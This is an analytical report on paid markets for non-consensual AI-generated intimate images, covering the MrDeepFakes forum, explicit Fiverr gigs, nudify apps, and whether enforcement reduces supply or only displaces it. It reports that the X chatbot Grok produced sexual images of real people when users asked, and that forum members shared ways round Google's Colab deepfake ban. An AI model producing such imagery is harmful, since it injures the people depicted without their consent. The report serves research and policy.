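# Paid markets for AI-generated intimate images and impersonation, and the enforcement against them

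## What is sold, by whom, and what would count as less of it

Synthetic intimate imagery is sexual imagery of a real, identifiable person made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Below, the term refers only to imagery made without that person's consent, which is the focus of public concern, unless otherwise stated. Some people make such images themselves with free tools. Others hire someone to make them or buy credits on an automated service. A related trade sells imitations of a person's face or voice for other purposes, including fraud. Both trades produce deepfakes, which are synthetic media that show an identifiable real person, whether sexual or not. Platforms, payment companies and governments have all acted against the sellers. It is much harder to establish whether less of the material exists as a result than to count closed sites and deleted listings.

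### What the category covers

Researchers have not agreed on terms, and the choice of terms changes any count of the material. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) uses its title phrase for fakes made with ordinary editing software as well as with AI, and keeps a separate term for the AI-made ones. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) treats synthetic imagery as one form of a wider category of abuse that also includes real photographs.

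AI-generated sexual images of wholly fictional characters fall outside the category. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4chan and Reddit, excludes them and notes that they are common on Reddit. Counting all explicit content there would badly overstate the abuse of real people.

Consent is a harder boundary to draw, because a listing that serves an adult who wants AI images of herself, or who runs an invented persona on a subscription site, may look just like one that serves a man with photographs of his former girlfriend. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman found 593 listings for explicit AI work on Fiverr, a large freelance marketplace. Of these, 82.8% offered features that would work on a real person's likeness, such as face swaps or images based on a customer's reference photos, while only 1.4% required photos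 of a real individual. Neither percentage measures non-consensual orders, because the buyer and seller settle what an order depicts after the buyer responds to the listing.

Public requests give a slightly better view. Users of the social network X can publicly ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, for images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) confirmed that in 1,526 of 50,041 conversations (3.05%), a user asked for synthetic intimate imagery and Grok produced it. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person depicted. Nobody could verify these claims, but excluding those conversations only lowers the share to 2.94%.

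### Tools and forms of sale

A base model is a general image or video generator that other people can adapt. It can often produce a film star's face without any add-on, but it cannot reproduce a private person's. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that enables a base model to depict one particular subject, such as a specific woman, and anyone who has the file can generate new pictures of her in scenes that never took place. A face swap replaces the performer's face in an existing picture or video with the target's. *AI Tech Abuse* (Henry, 2026) makes the same distinction between tools that manipulate existing media and tools that create new imagery from text or reference images. The distinction matters for enforcement because a LoRA can still be used to make more images of a person after the existing ones are deleted.

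Sellers reach buyers in four ways. On a forum, a buyer can place a commission, a custom order with a human maker. MrDeepFakes, a dedicated sexual-deepfake site that closed in May 2025, had a system for these orders that included seller reputations. On a general marketplace like Fiverr, the seller posts a gig, a listing at a fixed price. A bounty is a public request with a reward, and several makers may compete to fulfil it. The request can be for a LoRA, an add-on file for an image model that lets the buyer make the images themselves, as well as or instead of a finished picture. A self-service or "nudify" app has no human maker. The customer supplies an ordinary photo, spends credits, and gets back a sexual image of the person in it.

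In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 0.5% of respondents said they had paid someone to make deepfake pornography of an ordinary person, and 0.6% said they had made some themselves. Both figures are probably too low, because they rely on people admitting to it and because the researchers asked only the 28% of respondents who already knew something about the subject.

One reason people pay for images that hobbyist forums give away may be that strangers rarely fulfill requests. Medeiros and colleagues identified 17,702 requests for images on 4chan over 165 days in 2025 and found that 62 of them, about 0.4%, drew a reply containing what the person wanted. Software assigned those labels, and some replies on an anonymous board will not have been linked to the request, so the true rate may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make asking strangers dependable. People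 who want an image of a specific private person must otherwise learn the tools, use a free generator that will comply, or pay.

### The companies one purchase touches

Several businesses can stand between a buyer and an image, as a hypothetical purchase shows. A man sees an advertisement for a nudify app on a social network. The network or an advertising broker has been paid to show it to him. He could also have followed a link from another customer, since some apps give users credits for recruiting others. The advertisement or link leads to a website or to an app store run by Apple or Google. More than 100 such apps have appeared in those stores, according to an investigation cited by Medeiros and colleagues.

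The customer signs up under a false name and buys credits by card. A processor handles the transaction, an acquirer (the bank that serves the seller) receives the money, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules that both must follow. The woman in the photograph doesn't know who he is, and the app's operator may not either, but his own bank does. A web host keeps the service running, and a registrar keeps its domain name pointing at it. The operator may have built the service on a base model from a model host, a website where people upload and download models and LoRAs, but the customer never sees that part. If he later posts the image, the platform he posts it on is also involved.

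Gigs and commissions involve a slightly different set of companies than apps do, because a human maker does the work and sells it through a marketplace or forum. The maker still needs an AI model, a place to advertise and a way to collect money.

Any of these companies could refuse to provide its service, but a refusal does lasting damage only at a chokepoint, meaning an intermediary that many sellers need and few can replace. It is often unclear in advance which companies qualify. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) review earlier research in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, in which sites that lost mainstream advertising or card payments turned to fringe advertising networks or cryptocurrency. Yet MrDeepFakes shut down permanently after what its operators called a "critical service provider" withdrew. Medeiros and colleagues read US law as holding accountable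 those who post the images and the platforms that host them, but not the people who build the tools, teach others to use them or promote them.

### How many people report being targeted

The most widely cited figure comes from a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, which Umbach and colleagues conducted in May and June 2023 and published in 2024. In it, 2.2% of respondents reported victimisation by deepfake pornography. Specifically, 1.2% said someone had created it, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to, with some people reporting more than one of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2.2% as the share of people who said someone had generated intimate images of them, but that is the total for all three categories, and the figure for creation is 1.2%.

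The wording of the questions matters more than that slip. The 2.2% covers only deepfake videos, so it excludes still images, the main product of nudify apps. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a broader question from the same survey, which asked whether anyone had digitally altered an image of the respondent's face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way. 8.0% said yes, but that figure includes crude cut-and-paste jobs that involved no AI. The survey therefore gives a creation rate of either 1.2% or 8.0%, depending on the question, and neither figure describes today's trade.

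A newer survey comes closer. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had experienced some form of such abuse since turning 18, counting creation, sharing and threats. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes what is apparently the same survey, which covered tools ranging from apps that digitally undress a photo to custom-built models. This survey and the earlier one covered different countries and used different definitions, so they don't show that victimisation tripled. Australia was in both, and its rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7%, but the switch from deepfake videos to AI imagery of every kind could explain much of that rise. Among young people, one in 17 had been a target of deepfakes, according to a finding by the child-safety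 organisation Thorn reported in Education Week (2025).

Men report this abuse more often than women do (10.2% against 3.8% in the 2026 survey), although women report worse effects, including fear for their safety. Studies of the material itself, however, find mostly women. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) audited 5,872 members of national parliaments across the European Union and found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, or one in 14 female members and about one in 500 male members. Medeiros and colleagues found guides on 4chan linking to LoRAs of 141 celebrities, all women.

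Both sets of findings can be true. Surveys capture only what respondents know about and will disclose, so a woman who never learned that a colleague bought an image of her will answer "no". They also capture threats that never led to publication. In the 2023 data, the gap between men and women was clear for creation and threats but not statistically significant for sharing. Audits capture what a stranger can find, which mostly depicts famous people. They are the better guide to whom the public part of the trade targets, but nobody has a good count of private purchases of images of private people.

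### Early closures, and a test for reduced supply

Consumer deepfakes date from late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos that put female celebrities' faces onto pornographic performers. Reddit banned the community that formed around them in 2018, and MrDeepFakes emerged afterwards. In June 2019 the makers of DeepNude, an early app that turned photos of clothed women into nudes, shut it down after a public backlash. These closures removed the forum and the original app, but the trade continued elsewhere. Dawoud and colleagues describe the years since as successive waves of enforcement and migration.

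Displacement is activity that moves to another site or method after enforcement instead of ending. Supply reduction is a fall in the total made or offered, including whatever was displaced. To show a reduction, a researcher needs a baseline from before the intervention, a comparison group that the intervention did not affect, and a count of what moved elsewhere. The change in total supply can differ widely from the headline figure. As a hypothetical example, suppose a freelance site deletes 90% of its listings for synthetic intimate imagery.

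| Where the listings are (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The site that acts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other freelance sites | 2,500 | 2,900 |
| Forums and chat groups | 1,500 | 1,850 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,850 |

The site can accurately report that it removed 900 listings, but other venues gained 750 over the same period, so the total fell by only 150, or 3%, from 5,000 to 4,850. If listings for a similar but untouched service also fell by 3% in those months, the purge probably had no effect. If they grew by 10% instead, the expected total without the purge was 5,500, so the purge appears to have reduced listings by 650. Listings are also an imperfect measure of output, because one busy seller can fill more orders than fifty mostly inactive ones.

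Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro come close to running this test on real data. In the spring of 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing such images, and the site MrDeepFakes closed a week later. Their study tracked weekly posts, requests and new contributors on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. It used other genres of pornography on the same sites to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect had neither event occurred. A sustained drop below that estimate would have meant suppression, but activity was at or above it on all three sites. The study covers posts and requests, not sales, and does not include private groups.

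Most other evidence lacks at least one of the pieces. Shultz found that parliamentarians in countries with deepfake-specific laws were no less exposed than those elsewhere. This comparison has no baseline, and old images can still be found long after a law changes. Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of LoRAs and other resources on 4chan jumped in July and August 2025, a couple of months after the model host Civitai removed models of real people. Their data begin on 9 June, so they can't compare the jump with activity before the removal. They call it possible displacement, which is as much as the data can support.

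## Commissions on a dedicated forum

MrDeepFakes opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit banned the original deepfakes community, and closed in May 2025. It combined a "tube" site, where visitors watched sexual deepfake videos, with a forum, where members exchanged technical advice and could post requests offering money for custom videos.

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) is based on a copy of MrDeepFakes' public pages made in October and November 2023. The copy contained 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Most videos named the person depicted, and 3,803 people were named in total. The forum also held 830 threads in which someone offered to pay for a video. The researchers' percentages about buyers come from a random sample of 263 of these threads, which they labelled for what the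 buyer wanted and why. They paraphrased posts to make members harder to identify.

An earlier study, *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), covered the forum's first three and a half years, to August 2021. In that period members opened 448 threads offering money for sexual videos and 271 asking for them for free. MrDeepFakes had 70 paid requests in August 2021, compared with about seven a month in the original Reddit community. The study attributes the difference to the site's structure, which gave buyers and sellers a fixed place to meet.

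The market's growth rate after that is less clear. Han and colleagues report that public requests more than tripled from 2021. But the number of paid threads rose from 448 to 830 in a little over two years, or only about 14 a month, far below the August 2021 figure. Members or moderators may have deleted many threads in between, or that August may have been unusual.

### From request to delivery

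In their initial requests, most buyers named the target, and many pointed to usable footage, such as the target's social media accounts or a list of her films. In 31 of the 263 sampled requests, the buyer offered private or hand-picked source material, in some cases videos he had filmed at a musician's concerts. About 12% of requests specified high resolution or realism, about 5% were for several videos, and only 11 included a price.

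On MrDeepFakes, 94.7% of paid requests got at least one reply, with a median wait of 16 hours, compared with 72.9% and five days for free requests. These rates are not directly comparable to the 0.4% success rate for requests on 4chan, because a reply on MrDeepFakes was usually a sales pitch rather than a finished video.

Around 228 users answered requests, paid or free, but 10 to 15 of them answered a disproportionate share, and one replied to 531 requests. In many replies, sellers wrote little more than that they had sent a private message. In others, they linked to their earlier work on the tube site. Sellers also advertised there, and about a quarter of video descriptions gave contact details or invited private messages.

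Most bargaining then moved to private channels. Timmerman and colleagues found that paid threads averaged 442.5 views but only 1.8 replies, and the typical reply asked the buyer to make contact directly. In the later sample, 15% of buyers asked for private contact from the start, on the forum or through services such as Telegram and e-mail. The public record therefore shows who asked and who offered, but rarely what they agreed. Moderators marked only two of the 263 sampled threads as closed because a seller had fulfilled the request. The true number of completed orders is surely higher, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

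How buyers paid for commissions is also mostly hidden. The site sold its own tokens only for cryptocurrency, and members paid in Bitcoin through an outside processor. Verified sellers could accept tokens for video downloads and technical help, and as donations. About 35% of videos carried links to other sites, and roughly half of those links led to payment or subscription pages, on mainstream services such as PayPal, Ko-fi and Patreon as well as adult ones such as OnlyFans. Some sellers therefore had income that a mainstream company could have cut off.

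### Reputation in place of contracts

A buyer who paid in advance and received nothing had little recourse. He probably didn't know the seller's name, and he would have had to tell a court or a bank what he had ordered. Sellers worried that buyers would take the work and not pay. Markets for drugs and stolen credentials have the same problem, and MrDeepFakes handled it with badges, reviews and visible past work.

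The main badge was for "verified video creators". Applicants had to show that they had the necessary software or image collections and explain how they worked. They also needed at least three videos live on the site and an account at least 30 days old with no warnings from moderators. The site featured badge holders' videos, let them earn money on the platform and exempted their uploads from manual review. By late 2023, 488 users had the badge, under a third of everyone who had uploaded a video, and 55 of them had answered paid requests.

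The badge certified that a seller made his own videos, but not that he delivered on time, gave refunds or checked whether the person depicted had consented. Buyers could judge reliability from a forum thread of reviews, and a few asked to see a portfolio or said they wanted a well-reviewed seller. Nearly 2,000 of the site's video pages no longer worked when the researchers visited. About three quarters of the deleted videos were removed at their makers' request, apparently because many wanted to display only their best and latest work.

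Han and colleagues describe informal pressure but no formal procedure for disputes. One moderator complained that a low-priced seller had done such poor work for one of the moderator's own clients that he deserved a ban. In another thread, a buyer thanked a seller for sending a sample before the final version, which let him choose between options and gave him some protection against a bad result. Site leaders told members that they ran an honest community and did not want to scam anyone, but two of the verified sellers were staff members and moderators, so a buyer in a dispute with one of them would have been complaining to the seller's colleagues.

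This system depends on lasting accounts, which is one reason a general forum can't easily replace it. 4chan has no private messages, and its posters are anonymous unless they choose a name, so a seller there has almost no way to build up a record. In the threads that Medeiros and colleagues collected, only about 4% of comments came from users with a name.

### Prices and earnings

To find prices, the researchers searched all 2,863 posts in the paid threads for currency symbols. After discarding spam and irrelevant posts, they had 58 that stated what a buyer would pay or a seller would accept. The average price was $87.50. About 35% of quotes were for $100 or more, and 12% were for $200 or more. The paper gives no median, but these percentages mean it must be below $100.

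Quotes ranged from $1 to $1,500, and both extremes are unusual. The $1 offer was for a one-minute video within half an hour, excluding one kind of technically difficult scene. The $1,500 figure was a moderator's guess at the cost of hiring a special-effects professional for a scene he thought AI could not handle. If the average includes that guess, the other 57 quotes average only about $63.

Buyers said they would pay more for a video with several targets, difficult camera angles or a male target (because members had collected far less material on men). Each reason came from a single buyer, or 0.4% of the sampled requests, so these reasons show what could raise a price but not how often it did. Longer videos tended to cost more, but the correlation was weak (0.29, which would explain about 8% of the variation in price). Buyers who supplied their own set of face images could apparently get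 a discount.

Moderators warned buyers against offers of $10 to $50, saying nobody could do good work for so little. The moderator who gave the most explicit warning also sold videos, and so had an interest in discrediting cheaper rivals. The researchers still think the market had split in two, with quick, low-quality fakes at the bottom and custom work at the top. Automated apps were already serving the bottom tier. One community leader said AI had made fakes so easy to produce that it was now hard to earn money from them. The same leader said stricter laws had closed most subscription sites to celebrity fakes.

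The paper gives no total for what sellers earned. The researchers collected 292 Bitcoin addresses that uploaders had posted for donations, and 20% of these had received at least $1,000 since the account was created. They warn that these figures cannot support any firm claim about deepfake income, because they could not tell which payments were related to deepfakes. Advertised prices for downloads ranged from $2 to $32, but the number of sales is unknown.

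Multiplying the average price by the number of requests is also an unreliable way to estimate the size of the market. The result is trivial, about $73,000 for 830 threads over more than five years. It includes requests that never led to a sale, but it leaves out repeat orders, orders for several videos and every deal that began with a message to an uploader instead of a public thread. Those missing deals could easily be worth more than the requests that never led to a sale.

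Two rival sites had more posts than MrDeepFakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, 104,418 in the deepfake section of one rival, and 359,400 under the relevant tags on another. The tags on that last site also cover AI images of invented people and ordinary celebrity pictures, so the gap in actual abuse between it and MrDeepFakes is smaller than the counts suggest.

### Why buyers said they paid

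Han and colleagues sort buyers' motives into three groups: sexual gratification without the target's consent, power and masculinity, and contribution to the community. Sexual gratification was the most common, and 23.7% of the sampled requests explicitly tied the order to the buyer's own pleasure. Some buyers wrote as if they had a relationship with a celebrity they had never met. One buyer who asked for a fake sexual video of an actress said he loved her the way she was.

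The evidence for power as a motive consists of a few posts. One buyer thought a video might humble an actress whose ego he disliked. Another offered extra credit for making the scene look painful. Sellers showed interest in both jobs, and nobody on the forum objected. But the researchers labelled only 0.8% of requests as attempts to prove masculinity, and none as revenge, extortion or an attempt to ruin someone's reputation.

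In about 7% of requests, the buyer presented the order as a service to other members, usually by saying that no video of the woman existed yet and that many people would want one. In ten requests, buyers described deepfakes as art and their makers as artists. The researchers consider this motive new, since earlier accounts of online abuse assume that the perpetrator wants to hurt, silence or coerce someone. In the discussion threads that Timmerman and colleagues read, some members similarly defended deepfakes as a young art form, and others said that a video could not be violence. A vocal group thought it wrong to make sexual deepfakes without consent, although 98.5% of requests on the forum were for sexual material.

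These percentages reflect only the motives that buyers stated publicly. Most gave none, and a man who wanted revenge on a former girlfriend had good reason not to say so on a site that banned requests for non-celebrities. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a newer report by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), analyzes requests for deepfakes of women and concludes that control and power drive this activity more fundamentally than sexual gratification does, and that posters commonly want to humiliate the target in public. Both findings may be right, because a buyer who commissions a video of a film star he will never meet has different aims from someone who posts a fake nude to shame the woman in it.

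### Targets and the celebrity rule

The ten people who appeared most often were each in 400 to 900 videos, while more than 40% of the people named on the site appeared in only one. The researchers looked up the 1,942 most frequent targets, who account for over 95% of the videos. Of these targets, 95.3% were women. More than half were actors and 30% were musicians, and some were counted as both. Just over a third were American and 11% were Korean, many of them pop singers.

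Sellers could draw on a more mixed supply of material than that. Timmerman and colleagues examined the "facesets" that members shared, which are collections of face images for making videos of one person. These facesets covered 455 people, 31% of them men. Threads about women drew more than twice as many views on average.

The site's rules allowed only celebrities to be depicted, defined as people with more than 200,000 followers on TikTok, or 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch. Of the 1,942 people whom the researchers looked up, 271 (14%) fell far short. They found no online presence for 29 of them, and no account that met the threshold for the other 242. The clearest cases included 38 Guatemalan newsreaders with little or no social media following, who appeared in more than 300 videos by two uploaders.

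The 271 are not all private people, since a newsreader, for example, can be well known and still have few followers. Some targets may also have deleted their accounts after finding the videos. But the researchers checked only the more frequently depicted half of the list, and obscure people are more likely to be in the other half. NL Times, an English-language Dutch news site, reports that MrDeepFakes carried videos of about 80 Dutch celebrities, members of parliament and mayors, and that at least 20 of them filed criminal complaints. Many local politicians would presumably have too few followers to pass the follower test.

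The eight sampled requests that explicitly said the target was not a celebrity show more clearly how little the rule restrained sellers. One was for a girl the buyer liked, and another was for a woman the buyer described as his partner. Moderators removed neither request, and verified sellers responded to both. The buyer in the second case later posted that he had received the video, made from a few photos, within a week.

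A moderator's reply to another member, who wanted a deepfake of himself and offered to prove his consent, helps explain this. The moderator said that no rule forbade the request, that some makers would want solid evidence of identity, and that the site would not accept the finished video because it showed a non-celebrity. In practice, then, the celebrity rule applied mainly to what appeared on the tube site, and sellers could still deliver commissions privately. Each seller decided whether to require consent, and a buyer refused by one seller could ask another.

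Enforcement of other rules was weak too. The site prohibited depictions of rape, abuse and humiliation, but searches for related terms returned 1,017 videos, or 2.4% of the total. It also banned material depicting minors, yet one of the 263 sampled requests appeared to be for such material. Nobody replied publicly, but moderators left the request up.

### Free help and paid labour

Sales were a small part of the forum. Nearly 57% of threads were in the section on tools for making videos, where staff and experienced members wrote guides and answered questions. Members who had joined within the previous 45 days started 39% of question threads. About 81% of question threads got a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. Some experts used these threads to find customers for private tutoring.

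Members also gave away source material. Han and colleagues found 711 threads about sharing facesets, only two of which involved a request for payment. But when someone requested a faceset that did not yet exist, the thread led to a file link just 8% of the time. Assembling a good collection takes hours of tedious work, and few members would do that for a stranger. This helps explain why people paid for commissions on a forum full of free instructions. They were mostly paying for a maker's time, skill and computer, which cheaper and simpler tools have since made less necessary.

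The forum also helped deepfake makers adapt to changes at outside companies. In May 2022, Google banned deepfake training on Colab, a partly free cloud computing service that members recommended more than any other. Members soon reported interruptions and began sharing workarounds, some privately so that Google would not learn of them. Based on these discussions, Han and colleagues judge that such bans make deepfakes more expensive to produce and may deter people with less skill or money, but do not end the practice.

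Teaching people to make these images doesn't require verified sellers or a payment system, so it moves to a general forum more easily than the commission market does. Medeiros and colleagues linked people who shared guides, files and advice to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became an active maker on 4chan in 2025.

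## Listings on mainstream freelance sites

A general freelance marketplace already provides much of what MrDeepFakes had to build for itself. On Fiverr, a buyer can read a seller's reviews, pay through the site and ask the company to step in if the work never arrives. Fiverr reported 3.1 million active buyers at the end of 2025, down from 3.6 million a year earlier. The site bans all sexual content, but Dawoud and colleagues found sellers openly advertising explicit AI work there in November 2025.

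### Finding and sorting the listings

The researchers drew up 21 search phrases, used them to filter the page lists that Fiverr publishes for search engines, and followed links from the resulting gigs to related ones. This gave them 810 candidate gigs. For comparison, they collected 1,028 gigs from four ordinary categories: AI art, AI avatars, AI image editing, and logo design without AI.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by Anthropic, then read the text of all 1,838 gigs and recorded details of each in a standard form, including whether the work was explicit and which tools the seller named. It classed 593 of the 810 candidates (73.2%) as explicit. The other 217 used similar words for other reasons, such as to state that the seller did not do adult work.

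The 73.2% measures how well the search worked, so it doesn't indicate how common explicit gigs are on Fiverr. In the ordinary categories, 32 of 1,028 gigs (3.1%) were explicit, and most of those offered sexualised fictional characters. Avatar design had the highest rate, at 7.2%, and logo design had none. The 3.1% isn't a site-wide rate either, because Fiverr has more than 700 categories.

One researcher checked 200 gigs by hand, 100 that the model had flagged as explicit and 100 that it had not. All 100 flagged gigs were explicit. The paper reports that the model caught 71.4% of explicit gigs (its recall), which implies about 40 misses. But the paper's table of errors lists 57, which would lower recall to about 64%. Nearly all of those 57 gigs contained no explicit wording, so a model that read only text could hardly have caught them.

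The 593 is a minimum whichever number is right. The comparison with ordinary gigs is less certain, because the paper does not report how many of the misses came from the ordinary categories. If many did, the 3.1% understates how widespread explicit work is on Fiverr.

### What the headline percentages measure

The manual check covered only whether a gig was explicit. The paper reports no error rate for the model's other classifications, including those behind the 82.8% figure for deepfake-enabling features and the finding that 87.6% of the explicit gigs broke Fiverr's rules.

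The 87.6% comes from a model that the researchers told to flag a gig if it probably violated the policies of Instagram or TikTok, rather than Fiverr's. Since Fiverr prohibits all adult content, the share of genuinely explicit gigs that break its rules should be close to 100%. Some of the 593 gigs may be milder than their label, because the model could treat the word "sexy" or a mention of the subscription site OnlyFans as evidence of explicit content. But Fiverr also bans "sexually charged modeling", so many of those would break its rules anyway.

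The 82.8% may overstate how many sellers were equipped to copy a real person. The model was supposed to flag any gig that offered face swaps, work from reference photos or some other manipulation of identity. Only 22.0% of the explicit gigs advertised custom model training or work from a customer's photos, so the model flagged at least 60.8% on other grounds. The paper does not report how many offered face swaps. *AI-Generated NSFW Services Are Entering Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, 2026), a blog post about the study, gives photorealistic imagery as an example of a deepfake-enabling feature. That would include realistic pictures of women who don't exist, so the model may have flagged gigs that offered nothing else.

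The 1.4% figure for reference photos, by contrast, is probably too low. It represents about eight gigs, which the paper describes in one place as requiring photos of real people and in another as allowing them. The researchers' case study was a gig offering photorealistic images of a person, ordinary or explicit, with a face swap and an optional reference photo. A count of gigs that require photos would leave it out. More than eight sellers were therefore probably willing to work from a customer's photos, but the actual number is unknown.

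About 123 of the explicit gigs (20.7%) offered custom model training, which could include LoRAs of real women. Dawoud and colleagues say that nobody had documented paid training of explicit models before. It may be new to research on freelance sites, but *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) shows that users of the model host Civitai were already posting bounties for explicit material and deepfakes. Custom training can also give an invented character the same face in every picture, so these gigs are not proof of abuse.

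A breach of a ban on adult content is not evidence that someone didn't consent. The researchers bought nothing and contacted no sellers, and they acknowledge that they can't tell what sellers produced. Fiverr could find out much more because it has the messages, buyers' uploads and the finished work. An audit of a few hundred orders would show how often the person depicted was real, but finding out whether they consented would take further investigation.

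### New sellers, low prices and few sales

Among sellers of explicit gigs, 74.9% had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28.0% in the ordinary AI categories and 21.4% in logo design. Arrivals rose most sharply in July, August and November. Dawoud and colleagues suggest that sellers may have moved to Fiverr because MrDeepFakes closed in May, but they did not trace any seller from one site to the other. Several sellers had previously offered unrelated services on Fiverr.

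The researchers interpret the 74.9% as rapid growth, but a single snapshot can't distinguish growth from turnover. If Fiverr closes the accounts of sellers of explicit content faster than those of logo designers, the explicit-content sellers still visible will mostly be newcomers, even if their total number never changes. A banned seller who opens a new account will also look new. Turnover on this scale is plausible, since Fiverr blocked about 845,000 users in the European Union for account violations between mid-February and December 2024, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024*.

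Of the explicit gigs, 44.5% had made a sale, compared with 79.7% in AI art and 83.2% in logo design. Newer gigs have had less time to find buyers, which explains some of the gap. Median prices in the AI categories, including the explicit one, were between $10 and $25, and the most expensive explicit package cost $600. Buyers and sellers on MrDeepFakes quoted an average of $87.50 for custom videos, whereas the Fiverr medians appear to be for basic packages that a buyer can add to.

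About 27% of the explicit sellers were in the United States (14.3%) or the United Kingdom (12.8%). In the ordinary categories, between 26.7% and 36.5% of sellers were in Pakistan. The paper's discussion says that explicit sellers were mostly in the US and the UK, which its figures contradict. Sellers can disguise their location, although Fiverr forbids it.

### Estimating revenue

Fiverr does not publish what each seller earns, so the researchers estimated it by adding a gig's reviews and queued orders and multiplying the total by its basic price. The case-study gig had a basic price of $15, so with 20 reviews and three queued orders (invented numbers), its estimated revenue would be 23 × $15 = $345.

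This method misses buyers who left no review and counts those who chose a more expensive package as if they had paid the basic price. It can also overstate explicit sales, because a queued order may be cancelled, some reviews may date from when the price was lower, and many sellers offer ordinary images under the same gig. The result is also not sellers' take-home pay, since Fiverr kept 27.7% of what buyers spent on its marketplace in 2025.

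The researchers applied the formula to sellers with at least one sale.

| Category | Highest package price | Median revenue | Mean revenue | Largest revenue | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit AI work | $600 | $60 | $575 | $33,660 | 0.83 |
| AI art | $800 | $120 | $452 | $12,800 | 0.74 |
| AI avatars | $1,500 | $80 | $387 | $9,240 | 0.76 |
| AI image editing | $1,000 | $65 | $312 | $7,150 | 0.71 |
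| Logo design | $1,800 | $185 | $593 | $18,450 | 0.72 |

Half of the explicit sellers with any sales had made $60 or less, or four basic orders at $15. If each of the roughly 264 gigs with a sale belonged to a different seller, the whole segment had brought in about $152,000 since the gigs first appeared. One seller accounts for 22% of that estimate, and without that seller the mean per seller would fall from $575 to about $450. Fiverr's share of the $152,000 would be about $42,000, compared with total sales of more than $1.1 billion a year, so it has little financial reason to tolerate these sellers.

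The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a total is divided. It equals the sum of the differences in revenue between every pair of sellers, divided by the number of sellers times their total revenue. If four sellers earn $10, $20, $30 and $140, the differences between the six pairs are $10, $20, $130, $10, $120 and $110, which add up to $400. Their total revenue is $200, so the coefficient is 400 ÷ (4 × 200) = 0.5. It would be 0 if all four earned the same and 0.75 if one earned everything. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of sellers grows.

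A coefficient of 0.83 among the explicit sellers means that the earnings of two picked at random would differ by about $950 on average, far more than most had earned. Dawoud and colleagues also report that the top tenth took 60.7% of the revenue. That would be about 26 sellers sharing $92,000.

These two results are hard to reconcile. If the top tenth of sellers takes 60.7% of revenue, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed about 0.84. It gets that high only when roughly four fifths of sellers earn almost nothing and the next tenth earn nearly as much as most of the top tenth. Real markets are rarely so lopsided, so the two figures may cover different sets of sellers. Revenue is clearly concentrated either way, but the degree is uncertain.

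The researchers infer from the low price ceiling and the high concentration that the leading sellers succeed by filling many orders rather than by charging high prices. That may be right, but they do not report how many orders those sellers had filled.

### Personas for subscription sites

Many of these gigs seem aimed at people who want to run a business. OnlyFans appeared in 54.2% of the explicit gigs, Instagram in 29.5%, and Fanvue, a rival subscription site that allows AI-generated personas, in 24.1%. The most common pairing was Instagram with OnlyFans, at 22.6%. Dawoud and colleagues interpret this to mean that buyers attract followers with free pictures on Instagram and then charge them for explicit ones elsewhere.

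Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* describes how such a funnel works. The publication found half a dozen synthetic influencers with about a million Instagram followers between them. They had built their following by posting fake pictures of themselves with celebrities. One set of pictures, with the actor and wrestler John Cena, received more than 3.2 million likes. All but one had a profile on Fanvue. Indicator does not link the influencers to Fiverr sellers, but many of the gigs advertise this kind of product.

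The fake pictures with Cena are non-sexual deepfakes, and the explicit pictures for sale do not show a real person. An invented persona mainly harms subscribers who think they are paying a real woman. The subscription sites' rules on disclosing AI use are meant to prevent this deception.

A persona can also be built from a real woman's pictures, which makes her a victim too. Before generative AI, people were already using photos and videos of unsuspecting women to create fake personas and sell sexual content. International Business Times UK's *Olympic Stars Eileen Gu and Mikaela Shiffrin Targeted by Deepfake Porn* (2026) reports on fake athlete accounts that link to OnlyFans. A Fiverr seller who receives a folder of photos and an order for a "virtual model" may not know whether the woman in them is the customer, a stranger or AI-generated.

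Fiverr's ban also covers legitimate customers. An adult performer might pay someone to make pictures of her that she doesn't have time to pose for, much as some OnlyFans creators already use chatbots trained to write like them.

### Fiverr's rules and their enforcement

Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* prohibit nudity and sexually explicit content, whether real or AI-generated, in gigs, portfolios and finished orders, except in educational, scientific or artistic work. Fiverr's *Policy Violations Explained* lists "offering or requesting adult services" as a reason for restricting an account, so the rules also cover buyers.

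Fiverr's rules on deepfakes are less consistent. In May 2026, its *Community Standards* barred deepfakes and AI-generated imposters "for unlawful, sexual, or misleading purposes". By August, Fiverr had dropped that qualification and banned deepfakes "in any form". But its AI guidelines from the same month prohibit imitations of real people made without their consent, and its list of prohibited services refers to synthetic media made "without appropriate authorization". A freelancer could reasonably conclude from the guidelines and the list that a consensual deepfake is allowed. The adult-content ban still applies to explicit work, with or without consent.

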